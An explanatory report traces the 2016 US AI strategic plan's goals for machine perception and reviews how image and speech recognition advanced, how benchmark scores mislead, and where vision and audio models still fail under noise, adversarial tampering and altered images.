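# Enhancing the perceptual capabilities of AI systems

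## What did the 2016 plan ask for, and why?

Machine perception is the process of turning sensor readings into a description of the surroundings that a system can act on. Phones use it to transcribe speech, and driverless cars use it to detect cyclists in the rain. In October 2016, the US government named better machine perception as a target for long-term public research in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, published by the National Science and Technology Council.

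The White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies through the council. A task force of officials from science, defence and intelligence agencies wrote the plan that summer under the council's computing subcommittee, NITRD. The plan has seven strategies and covers perception in one paragraph under the first, long-term research. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The task force set broad objectives for such spending and left each agency to choose its projects.

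### From sensor to action

When a car approaches a crossing, its sensors first produce raw numbers. The camera gives a grid of brightness and colour values, and the radar gives the timing and frequency of returning echoes. None of these numbers is labelled "pedestrian". Software then extracts features from them, such as an outline or a cluster of echoes moving together. Next, it combines the results from all the sensors, often with prior knowledge such as a map, into a single estimate, such as a person eleven metres ahead, walking left. Engineers call this step sensor fusion and each kind of input (images, sound, radar, text) a modality.

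The plan calls the combined model of the state of the world "situational awareness." A planner, the part of the software that chooses actions such as braking, relies only on that model. If the pedestrian is missing from the model, the planner will not brake for them.

In most current systems, a neural network extracts the features. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers, called parameters, often millions of them. Engineers give the network training data, usually examples paired with the right answers, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to bring the outputs closer to those answers. The engineers then measure accuracy on test data kept out of training, because a network can score well on familiar examples just by memorising them. A benchmark is a shared test with a fixed scoring rule, so that different groups can compare results.

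Two common perception tasks are classification and detection. Classification means identifying what a whole image or recording contains. Detection means identifying each object and where it is, typically by drawing a labelled box around it. The difference hardly matters for a photograph of one dog on a lawn, but it matters a lot for a street with forty half-hidden people, because the software must also work out how many people there are.

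### The five requests

The task force wrote its wishes for perception as a few dense sentences. Separated out, they come to five requests:

1. Sensors that capture data at longer distances, with higher resolution and in real time.
2. Systems that integrate data from many sensors and other sources, including remote computers in the cloud, both to establish what is there now and to predict what will happen next.
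3. Better detection, classification, identification and recognition of objects, especially in cluttered scenes and when things are moving.
4. Much better perception of people, through a suitable combination of sensors and algorithms, so that machines can work with them more effectively.
5. A framework for calculating uncertainty and propagating it through the whole process, so that a system can put a confidence level on its situational awareness.

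The last request, to propagate uncertainty, means carrying the uncertainty in each estimate through every later calculation, so that it reaches the planner in some usable form. Suppose the camera software gives a 70% chance that a shape is a person, and the radar places the shape at eleven metres, give or take two. If the fusion step passes on only "person, eleven metres", without the 70% or the two-metre margin, the planner cannot distinguish a firm sighting from a guess.

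None of the plan's five requests has a numerical target or a deadline. The plan gives no baseline for "longer" or "higher", so a sensor maker who added ten metres of range would technically have met the first request. That suits a document meant to guide research over decades, but it makes whether the requests have been met a matter of judgement.

### A mixed picture of 2016

According to the task force, machines first surpassed people at chess in 1997, at image and speech recognition in 2015, and at the board game Go in 2016. But it also reported that overlapping objects easily confused most machine vision systems, while children could sort out such scenes without effort. Image recognition still depended on people labelling thousands of examples by hand.

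Both statements can be true, because the 2015 milestones were results on particular benchmarks. A system can beat people on a fixed set of test images and still fail to recognise objects on a crowded kitchen table. But a reader who saw only the plan's list of milestones would wonder why perception needed a research programme.

The plan showcases perception research with a boxed example on cancer pathology. In a 2016 contest called the Camelyon Grand Challenge, teams built software to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using digitised microscope slides. The box gives error rates of 7.5% for the winning system, 3.5% for a pathologist and 0.5% for the two combined. The underlying paper shows that the 7.5% is not the share of slides the software got wrong, although that is the natural reading.

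*Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) described the winning system. The organisers supplied 270 slides for training and held back 130 for the test. The team cut the training slides into millions of patches, each 256 pixels square, and trained a 27-layer network to separate tumour patches from normal ones. Many early errors were false alarms on healthy tissue that resembles cancer, so the team added more patches of that tissue and trained again. To classify a new slide, the system combines the patch scores into a heatmap of likely tumour. A second algorithm takes 28 measurements from the heatmap, such as the share of tissue that looks cancerous, and turns them into one probability for the slide. The contest had a separate score for locating individual tumours, on which the software got 0.705 and the pathologist 0.733.

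The "error rate" comes from the classification scores. To use such probabilities, someone must choose a threshold above which a slide counts as cancerous. A low threshold catches more cancers and also flags more healthy slides. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots the share of cancerous slides caught against the share of healthy slides wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous slide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. The plan's error rate is one minus the AUC, give or take rounding:

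| Reader of the slides | AUC | One minus AUC | "Error rate" in the plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winning system | 0.925 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| One pathologist | 0.9664 | 3.36% | 3.5% |
| Both combined | 0.9948 | 0.52% | 0.5% |

7.5% is the chance that the software puts a random pair of slides in the wrong order. It is not the misdiagnosis rate, which depends on the threshold. Software could rank every slide perfectly and still misdiagnose half of them if someone set the threshold badly.

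The comparison also rests on a single pathologist, and the combined figure comes from merging two sets of predictions. It does not come from watching a doctor use the software. Still, Wang and colleagues had an interesting reason for the improvement: the software's mistakes and the pathologist's were not strongly correlated, so each could cover for the other. (Two members of the team had co-founded a company in the field, PathAI.)

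Later results were mixed. By the end of the contest in November 2016, the best algorithm had reached an AUC of 0.994 without human help, according to *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment in Future Breast‐Conserving Surgery*. Pathologists working under time pressure reached 0.810. In a later hospital trial, *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases*, pathologists had a sensitivity (the share of real metastases they caught) of 60% with AI help and 55.8% without it. That gain is modest next to the 85% cut in error that the plan advertised. Time per assessment fell more strikingly, from 6 minutes 4 seconds to 3 minutes 41 seconds, but this result rests on 27 timings of two pathologists, and the trial was not randomised.

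### Why public money?

The task force's rule for choosing priorities was that federal research should concentrate on areas that industry is unlikely to address. Perception fits that rule awkwardly, because industry was already working on it. By 2016, phones recognised speech and cash machines read handwritten cheques. The National Science and Technology Council reported that venture capital for AI startups rose fourfold between 2013 and 2014. For the two 2015 milestones, it cited papers by researchers at Microsoft and Baidu, which both had strong commercial reasons to continue.

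The plan gives no figure for industry spending on vision and speech, and its perception paragraph does not identify which of the five requests companies would neglect. Companies would probably have neglected some more than others. Object recognition and better cameras had obvious buyers. A general method for propagating uncertainty is harder to sell, since competitors can copy it as soon as someone publishes it.

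The task force made the economists' case for public funding, which is that companies underinvest in public goods because they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit. It also argued from history that the foundations of deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, date from the 1960s and took more than thirty years of further research to pay off commercially. It also pointed to fields without a consumer market, including public health, environmental sustainability and national security. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the historical point, crediting government-funded research with the origins of neural networks.

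The history shows that public money mattered before there was a market for image recognition. It is much weaker evidence for the value of more federal money once the largest technology companies are competing in the field. By the plan's own rule, there is a good case for funding the uncertainty framework and perception in settings with no paying customer, but a rather weak one for funding recognition in general.

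Three years after the plan, in November 2019, the White House published NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report*, which groups federal projects by the strategies they serve. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, counted 23 agencies in it. One of the highlights was AI Next, a campaign by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its aims included making AI systems more robust and reliable, which bears directly on perception. A clearer example of perception research, from outside the report, is DIVA, a programme of the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, to recognise activities in video, such as a person carrying an object. A manager quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications, stressed that the software identifies the activity and not the individual.

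A list like this shows that agencies were funding relevant work, but not that they did so because of the plan. The report describes the agencies' entries as highlights that "offer a glimpse", so failures and abandoned projects would not appear. The list also doesn't compare this work with what agencies would have funded anyway, and AI Next, for one, combined new programmes with existing ones.

### The paragraph's later life

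The first revision came in 2019, under a new administration. Nearly fifty organisations and individuals had sent comments, and none asked the government to drop a strategy. The National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) therefore kept the 2016 wording of the original strategies, including the wording on perception, and added new material in shaded boxes above it. In one box, it called for work on the connection between perception and attention in machine learning. It also changed the funding rule slightly, so that federal research should now go where industry was unlikely to act "on their own", which leaves more room for partnerships.

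The White House's *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2023) revised the perception paragraph. Perceiving people now included perceiving their attention and emotion. The plan added privacy as a complication in designing real systems, and listed "edge devices", meaning computers at or near the sensor, alongside the cloud as sources of data. It also replaced the request for "a framework" for uncertainty with one for "methods and techniques", which is easier to satisfy because separate tools would do. Otherwise all five requests remained, and the text still described recognising objects in clutter and motion as challenging.

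In April 2025 the government asked for advice on rewriting the whole plan. The National Science Foundation published the request, which kept the emphasis on areas that industry is unlikely to address. Its long list of possible priorities does not name perception, but it includes robustness in dynamic environments and physically embodied AI, which both require perception. The government posted 333 replies in NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*. That July the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for the new plan to be published. The new plan seems not to have come out in the following year, since the page of comments was still at the top of NITRD's AI listing in June 2026.

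Other documents have set the direction in the meantime. In September 2025, the annual memo on research budgets put AI and quantum computing first, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). Its successor, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), dated July 21, 2026, returns to the old rule in firmer language. Given the scale of private investment, Kratsios and Vought told agencies using AI for scientific discovery to prioritise work that industry is unlikely to pursue. They described the government's main AI-for-science programme as an alternative to crowding into subfields that already have plenty of private capital. They also listed uncertainty quantification among the mathematical topics that deserve foundational research money, so at least part of the fifth request is work they think the government should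 fund.

A month later, the White House published its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), with an appendix of technologies critical to national security. The appendix lists "Perception, recognition, and sensor fusion" as an illustrative subfield of AI. Agencies are to keep a dedicated research focus on US leadership in each broad area. They should seek partnerships with companies for early and middle stages of development, and in most cases rely more on the private sector for later stages. The strategy suggests advanced sensing as one area for this greater reliance on the private sector.

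## How did machines learn to recognise images and speech?

Around 2010, most programs for recognising objects relied on features that engineers had designed by hand, such as a formula for summarising the edges in a small area of a photo. The programs learned from examples only how to assign a label based on those features. The systems behind the plan's 2015 milestones learned the features as well. For images, they used convolutional networks, a design that engineers had used to recognise handwritten digits since about 1990.

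### Learning from labelled photographs

A convolutional network scans an image with filters, which are small grids of adjustable numbers, often three by three. The network lays a three-by-three filter over nine pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by the number on top of it, adds up the nine products and moves the filter along. If the filter has −1 down its left side, 0 in the middle and +1 down its right side, the total is large wherever a dark area meets a bright one to its right, so the filter marks vertical edges. The next layer scans those results with its own filters and can pick out corners, and later layers can pick out wheels or ears. Training sets the numbers in the filters, so nobody has to design them. Because each filter passes over the whole image, a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere.

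To recognise everyday photographs, these networks needed far more examples and faster computers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes where the examples came from. ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that paid online workers checked against nearly 22,000 nouns and phrases. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of these categories, with over a million images for training and 100,000 for the test. Each photo has one official label even if it shows several things, so the software gets five guesses. The usual score, the top-5 error rate, is the share of photos for which none of the five is the official label.

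| Date | System | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | Contest winner, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, 8 layers | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, 22 layers | 6.7% |
| February 2015 | Six Microsoft networks combined | 4.94% |
| December 2015 | ResNet, up to 152 layers, several networks combined | 3.57% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto built AlexNet and trained it on two graphics processors, chips made for video games but also suited to the arithmetic in neural networks. After their win, researchers tried adding more layers, which can build more complex features, but this stopped working beyond a couple of dozen layers.

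*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared two networks that differed mainly in depth. With one guess per photo, the 18-layer network had an error of 27.94% and the 34-layer network 28.54%. The deeper network did worse even on its own training images, so memorisation does not explain the gap. In principle, the extra layers could have passed their input along unchanged, making the deeper network exactly as good as the shallower one, but training failed to find that solution.

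He and colleagues fixed this with a shortcut that carries a block's input x around the block and adds it to the output, so that the block computes F(x) + x. If a block should leave its input unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which is easy. With shortcuts, the error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03%. They could only conjecture why plain deep networks train so badly, but the shortcut worked well enough for them to build a network with 152 layers.

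### One person's score

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), which reported the 4.94% error rate, has "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its title. The human error rate used for comparison was 5.1%, based on one person's results.

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test photo beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. One annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. He got 5.1% wrong, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same photos. He was Karpathy, one of the researchers, who described doing the labelling in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong. If the field had adopted 12.0% as the human level, machines would have passed it by 2014 at the latest.

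Karpathy's 5.1% error rate was measured on 1,500 images, so chance alone could have moved it by about 1.1 percentage points either way. The 4.94% result was therefore too close to his to count as better, but ResNet's 3.57% was low enough to show that it outperformed him at this task.

The task was strange, though. Karpathy made about 76 mistakes. In 28 of them he confused similar breeds or species (the list has over a hundred kinds of dog), and in 18 he didn't realise that the right category existed. Without those, his error rate would have been about 2%. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as sunglasses on a standing person, and Russakovsky and colleagues found no human errors of that kind. The top-5 score measures only classification, whereas a car or a robot also has to detect objects and track how they move.

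### Learning from captions

The networks in the contest could answer only with one of their 1,000 labels. To add a category, someone had to collect and check hundreds more photographs. Radford, Kim and colleagues avoided this work in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) by using text that people had already put next to pictures online. Their model, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from 400 million pairs of images and text. To cover many subjects, the team searched for pairs matching 500,000 words and phrases and took at most 20,000 pairs for each.

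Researchers first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word. It learned slowly because people can describe the same photo in many different ways. The researchers then switched to the easier task of picking the right caption from a batch. This change and a simpler treatment of the text made training about twelve times as efficient.

CLIP has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of numbers. One takes images and the other takes text, and both produce lists of the same length. The similarity of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a photo shows a dog on a beach, and the batch has three captions:

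| Caption | Similarity | Divided by 0.05 | Exponential | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A dog on a beach | 0.30 | 6 | 403.4 | 0.72 |
| A horse on a beach | 0.25 | 5 | 148.4 | 0.27 |
| A bowl of soup | 0.10 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.01 |

The temperature is 0.05. Each caption's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of all three exponentials, 559.2. Training tries to reduce the loss, called the contrastive objective, which is minus the natural logarithm of the right caption's probability. Here the loss is −ln 0.72, or 0.33. If the horse caption were the right one, the loss would be 1.33, and training would change both encoders more sharply. In either case, training moves the image's list closer to the right caption's list and away from the others.

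Without the temperature, the probabilities would be 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, because cosines are never far apart. CLIP started with a temperature of 0.07 and adjusted it during training. Its real batches held 32,768 pairs, so each photo had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. The loss also measured how well the model matched each caption to the right photo.

A trained CLIP can then sort photos into categories described only in words. The user writes "a photo of a zebra", "a photo of a horse" and so on, and CLIP picks the category with the highest probability. CLIP got 76.2% of ImageNet photos right this way with one guess each. It matched an early ResNet without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which the ResNet had trained. Wording affected accuracy, and averaging over 80 phrasings added 3.5 points. A bare name can also be ambiguous, as with "crane", which ImageNet uses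 for both a bird and a machine.

CLIP was weak at counting objects, reading traffic signs, judging the distance to the nearest car and spotting tumours in lymph nodes. A likely reason is that online captions seldom mention such things. Hand-made labels were also still useful. On most of the datasets Radford and colleagues tried, a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features and labelled examples did 10 to 25 points better than CLIP with category names alone.

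Captions also describe a picture as a whole and skip most of its detail. DINOv3, a current vision-only model from Meta, learns without text. Its training method, self-distillation, gives two copies of a network different crops of the same photo. Training adjusts one copy, the student, to match the output of the other, the teacher, whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the student's. The trained model produces a detailed description of every small patch of an image. *VIVAS* (Kan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rated it excellent at marking the exact boundaries of objects and their parts, but noted that it has no link to words. In 2016, systems that traced such boundaries were normally trained on hand-drawn outlines.

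### How a language model receives an image

A multimodal model, which takes in text together with images or sound, usually joins an encoder to a language model. The software first cuts an image into square patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image 224 pixels square gives 256 of them, each a list of 588 colour values. The encoder, often trained like CLIP, turns each patch into a new list of numbers that includes information from the other patches. A patch of brown fur next to an ear therefore gets a different list from a patch of brown fur on a coat.

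An alignment module then converts these lists to the length that the language model uses for words. Engineers call the converted lists visual tokens. The language model generates the answer one word or part of a word at a time. It computes the probability of each possible next piece from the visual tokens, the user's question and the answer so far.

The language model works only from what the encoder and the alignment module pass on. Kan and colleagues argued that ordinary training discards fine detail because the loss depends only on the text. If the answer is "a kitchen", the model isn't rewarded for keeping the pattern on the tiles. They added a second task, predicting visual tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 built from DINOv3's features and those of a CLIP-like encoder. In a comparison of small training runs, scores rose on all twelve tests. The gain was 6.5 points on questions about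 whether an object is present, but under two points on several other tests.

A visual vocabulary built from pixels alone lowered all twelve scores. In this case, extra visual training helped only when it was both detailed and connected to language.

### From sound to text

A speech system starts from a list of air-pressure readings, commonly 16,000 a second. These lists are hard to work with because two recordings of the same word can look very different. Most systems therefore turn the sound into a spectrogram, a picture with time running across and pitch running up. OpenAI's speech model Whisper measures the energy in each of 80 pitch bands over a 25-millisecond window, then moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and repeats, so one second of sound becomes about 100 columns of 80 numbers. Vowels appear as stacks of horizontal stripes, and an "s" appears as a smear near the top.

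Turning the columns into letters is harder, because nobody has marked where each letter starts. Older systems used a chain of separately built parts, including a pronunciation dictionary. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), from the Chinese company Baidu, replaced most of the chain with one network. For each time step, the network gives a probability to every letter, to a space and to a "blank". A simple rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so that "ll_eff_t" becomes "left". Training adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that reduce to the correct text, so nobody has to mark when each letter is spoken. A separate language model still helped to choose between likely transcripts.

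The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "turn left at the next light" and the software writes "turn left at next lights", it has deleted "the" and substituted "lights" for "light". That is two errors in six words, or 33%. All errors count equally, so writing "right" for "left" would count the same as writing "lights" for "light", even though the first mistake would send a driver the wrong way.

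Amodei and colleagues compared Deep Speech 2 with online workers paid to transcribe clips of about five seconds. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the better transcript counted. On clear recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, the workers had an error rate of 5.83% and Deep Speech 2 had 5.33%. On speech recorded in buses, cafés and streets, the workers had 11.84% and Deep Speech 2 had 21.79%. The workers also did better on most accents. The plan's 2015 milestone for speech was therefore met for clear recordings of people reading aloud, but not for speech in noisy places.

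Amodei and colleagues suspected that there was little room left for improvement on clean speech, but by 2021 the best error rate on the same clips was 1.4%, far below that of the paid workers.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, explained why scores like this mislead. The workers had no practice on LibriSpeech, while the best systems had trained on hundreds of hours of it, so the test measured general skill in people and specialised skill in machines. Systems trained on LibriSpeech could match a person on that test and still make about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings.

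The same paper introduced Whisper, which learned from 680,000 hours of online audio with transcripts, compared with about 12,000 hours for the English version of Deep Speech 2. The team filtered out transcripts that other software had produced, using signs such as text all in capitals. Whisper's encoder processes the spectrogram, and its decoder is a language model that writes the transcript piece by piece from the audio and the words so far. Context helps it choose between words that sound alike, though it can also produce fluent text that nobody spoke. Early versions tended to add the speaker's name, nearly always wrongly, because many online transcripts include speakers' names.

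Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a LibriSpeech-trained system that had the same 2.7% error rate on clean audiobooks. Across 13 other sets of recordings, Whisper's error rate averaged 12.8% and the other system's 29.3%. They also sent 25 recordings to professional transcription services. The services that used only human transcribers had error rates less than a percentage point lower than Whisper's, which is much stronger evidence of near-human accuracy than the 2015 comparison.

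### Speech and sound in 2026

The newest audio models are built like the image models above, with an audio encoder feeding a language model. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) introduced one called Audex and compared it with rivals, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni and a 2023 version of Whisper:

| Word error rate | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen3-Omni Instruct | Audex 30B |
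| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean audiobooks | 2.01% | 1.28% | 1.34% |
| Audiobooks, noise as strong as the voice | 4.24% | 2.75% | 3.26% |
| Audiobooks, noise three times as strong | 9.30% | 7.43% | 9.37% |
| Company earnings calls | 11.29% | 10.47% | 11.92% |
| Meetings | 15.95% | 11.44% | 17.24% |

Added noise has little effect on speech recognition until it drowns out the voice. Meetings are harder to transcribe, since people interrupt each other and rarely speak as clearly as someone reading a book. Cohere's Transcribe, an open transcription-only model from March 2026, brought the error rate on meetings down to 8.13%, compared with 1.25% on clean audiobooks.

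Small differences between such scores mean little. Developers commonly quote the public ranking described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), and one of its test sets consists of European Parliament speeches. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 3% of the words in that set's official transcripts are wrong. A perfect transcriber would therefore have a measured error rate of about 3%, and software that reproduced the mistakes would score better. The researchers found that the highest-scoring open models do reproduce the mistakes, and that these models often still write the correct number when it has been silenced in the recording. The effect was weaker for speakers recorded after the models were trained, so some of the models' apparent skill comes from familiarity with the test.

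Commercial dictation raises the same problem of what to score against. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini had an error rate of about 7% for English in a quiet room and under 3% with a fan running, though the fan presumably didn't improve recognition. More than half of the quiet-room errors were extra words not in the script. If a speaker strayed from the script, the added words would count as errors even if the transcript were flawless. In other languages the total error rate was nearly 11%.

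Speech from police body cameras is much harder to transcribe. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system based on Whisper made 157 errors in a 484-word recording, a rate of 32%. Cleaning up the sound first made the transcript worse, apparently because it also removed detail that Whisper uses.

Sounds other than speech have no agreed transcript, so researchers mostly test models on them with multiple-choice questions. On MMAU, a broad test of this kind, Audex got 81.5% right for everyday sounds and 77.5% for music, while Qwen3-Omni had the best overall average in the comparison, at 77.5%. Both scored about 90% on yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a particular sound occurs in a recording, where guessing would score about 50%. A smaller Audex, with about a fifteenth of the parameters, was only 0.3 points worse at transcribing clean speech but about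 six points worse on MMAU. This is probably because transcription depends mostly on the encoder, while answering questions about a recording also requires the language model's knowledge and reasoning.

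## When does machine perception still fail?

Most of the scores so far come from test data that closely resembles the training data. In use, lenses get dirty, fog comes down, and a few people try to fool the software. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use. Robustness is how well accuracy holds up under such a shift or under tampering.

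### Blur, snow and new photographs

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by degrading ImageNet photos in 15 ways, including blur, noise, snow and fog, at five severities each. They asked researchers not to train on it. For each kind of damage, they added up a network's error rates over the five severities and expressed the total as a percentage of AlexNet's, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better.

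ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with shortcut connections, had a 45% lower error rate than AlexNet on clean photos (23.9% against 43.5%). On damaged photos, its errors were only about 23% lower, with an average score of 76.7 against AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much the damage added to each network's errors, and found almost no progress since AlexNet.

A shift can also be too subtle to notice. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photos, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The networks' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photos, though their ranking hardly changed. Small, unintended differences in how people picked the photos seem to have been enough to cause the drop. If the cause had been years of competition favoring networks that happened to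 suit the original test photos, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost the least.

Large pretrained models have since closed much of the gap on ImageNet-C, partly because their training data from the web already includes blurred and badly compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein et al., 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that rarely occur online, such as covering a photo with unrelated stickers or rebuilding it from tiny pictures of other things. One large network, first trained in the same way as CLIP, sorted 99.8% of clean photos correctly into 16 categories but only 24.6% of those with stickers. After training on the distortions, it reached 67.4%, so the stickers had left some useful information visible.

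Nineteen people did the same task in a laboratory. The best models roughly matched the best person on three of the six distortions and did far better on the other three. People saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds and would probably have done better with more time. Still, this is good evidence that machines are no longer especially weak at classifying strangely distorted pictures.

Multimodal models have an uneven record. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) gives these accuracies on questions about scientific figures:

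| Figure | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 91.6% | 90.2% |
| Noise added | 91.3% | 90.2% |
| Low contrast | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| Rotated | 70.2% | 72.0% |

Noise barely lowers scores, but rotating the page lowers them by about 20 points. This fits the training-data explanation, since people rarely post charts sideways.

Crowded scenes, which the 2016 plan singled out, are still hard for many models. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested 27 open models and six commercial ones. All the open models counted less accurately as the number of objects rose from 1–3 to 21–50. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed far more accurate than the rest.

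### Deliberate tampering

Machine perception can fail because of natural conditions such as fog or because of deliberate attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich formally define corruption robustness as average accuracy over the damage that normally occurs, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst change an attacker can find within a size limit. A system can do well on the first measure and still do terribly on the second.

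A very simple classifier shows why changes too small to see can make a machine misclassify an image. Suppose it multiplies each number in an image by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "dog" if the total is above zero. An image 224 pixels square has 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. An attacker shifts every number by one brightness step out of 255, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Every shift lowers the total, which falls by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the total started at 2, it is now negative and the classifier no longer answers "dog". Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.015, too little to change the answer.

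Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave similarly over very small changes. Engineers use a calculation to work out how to adjust a network's parameters, and an attacker can use the same calculation to work out how to adjust the pixels.

The main defence is to train the network on attacked images labelled with the right answers. Researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a public ranking, often using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten categories. Ordinary classifiers get nearly 100% on the untouched photos. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports 74% accuracy under a standard set of attacks, about three points above the previous best. The paper predicts that more computing power would raise this to about 90% at most. People would also level off near 90%, because some attacks make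 the picture look like something else. Defences could therefore in principle improve by about 16 points, not the full 26 between 74% and 100%.

Outside the laboratory, attackers can try to fool a vision model by sticking a printed patch on an object, since they can't edit the camera's pixels. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested such patches on models small enough to run on edge devices. Against InternVL3-2B, a multimodal model with about two billion parameters, the attack worked 57.7% of the time on images like those used to design the patches and 35.4% on images from Waymo's driverless cars.

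The lower figure is not very reassuring. On the first set, the model reported no object in nearly all the failures. On the Waymo images, such omissions fell to 4.6% of cases, and in most of the remaining failures the model put the object in the wrong place or mislabelled it. Downstream software can sometimes notice that an expected object is missing, but a confident report of the wrong object looks like any other report. Conventional detectors still failed mostly by omission.

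### Seeing what is usually there

A multimodal model can miscount a pig's legs even when nobody is attacking it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes a test using pictures of familiar things with one detail changed. Five leading models of the time counted perfectly on the original pictures, but when an animal had one extra leg, they were right for only 1.01% of birds and 2.50% of four-legged animals.

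When a model miscounts the legs in an altered image, it may have missed the extra leg, or found it and answered "four" anyway. In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases by asking extra questions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model with about eight billion parameters. The model correctly answered 4.2% of 332 counting questions about altered images. When told to draw a box around each leg or other part, it drew the right number of boxes 28.6% of the time. It answered every question correctly when a sentence giving the count replaced the picture, although this only required it to repeat a number.

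| Boxes | Answer | Share of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong number | Wrong | 69.3% |
| Right number | Wrong | 26.5% |
| Right number | Right | 2.1% |
| Wrong number | Right | 2.1% |

The model did not use its own correct boxes in about a quarter of cases, but most of its failures began with errors in the boxes. Ding and colleagues then gave the model its boxes before asking for the count. Combined with a more detailed version of the image, this raised accuracy from 8.1% to 29.8%. The same method didn't help InternVL3.5-8B, whose boxes were usually wrong.

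Larger models make the same mistake less often. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and altered images. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B had the best score on the altered images, 64.6%. People scored 97.5%, but that is based on a majority vote of 25 people per image, which removes individual slips.

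In about 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number of parts for the thing shown. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture itself seems to prompt the usual answer. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, and so did a warning that some images had been altered. The models made errors much more often when parts were missing than when parts were added.

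Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in their main test. Switching it on for four of the open models added only 3.8 points. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 dropped from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones. However, the questions made the test harder by first reminding the model of the usual fact.

None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% on Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, which tests ordinary object counting. Those scores don't show how well either model would count the legs of a five-legged pig, because a model can score well on ordinary pictures partly by relying on what such pictures usually show.

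Extra training has so far helped only narrowly. In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training two small models on simple computer-drawn animals raised their scores on altered animals from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Gains on other objects were much smaller and less consistent.

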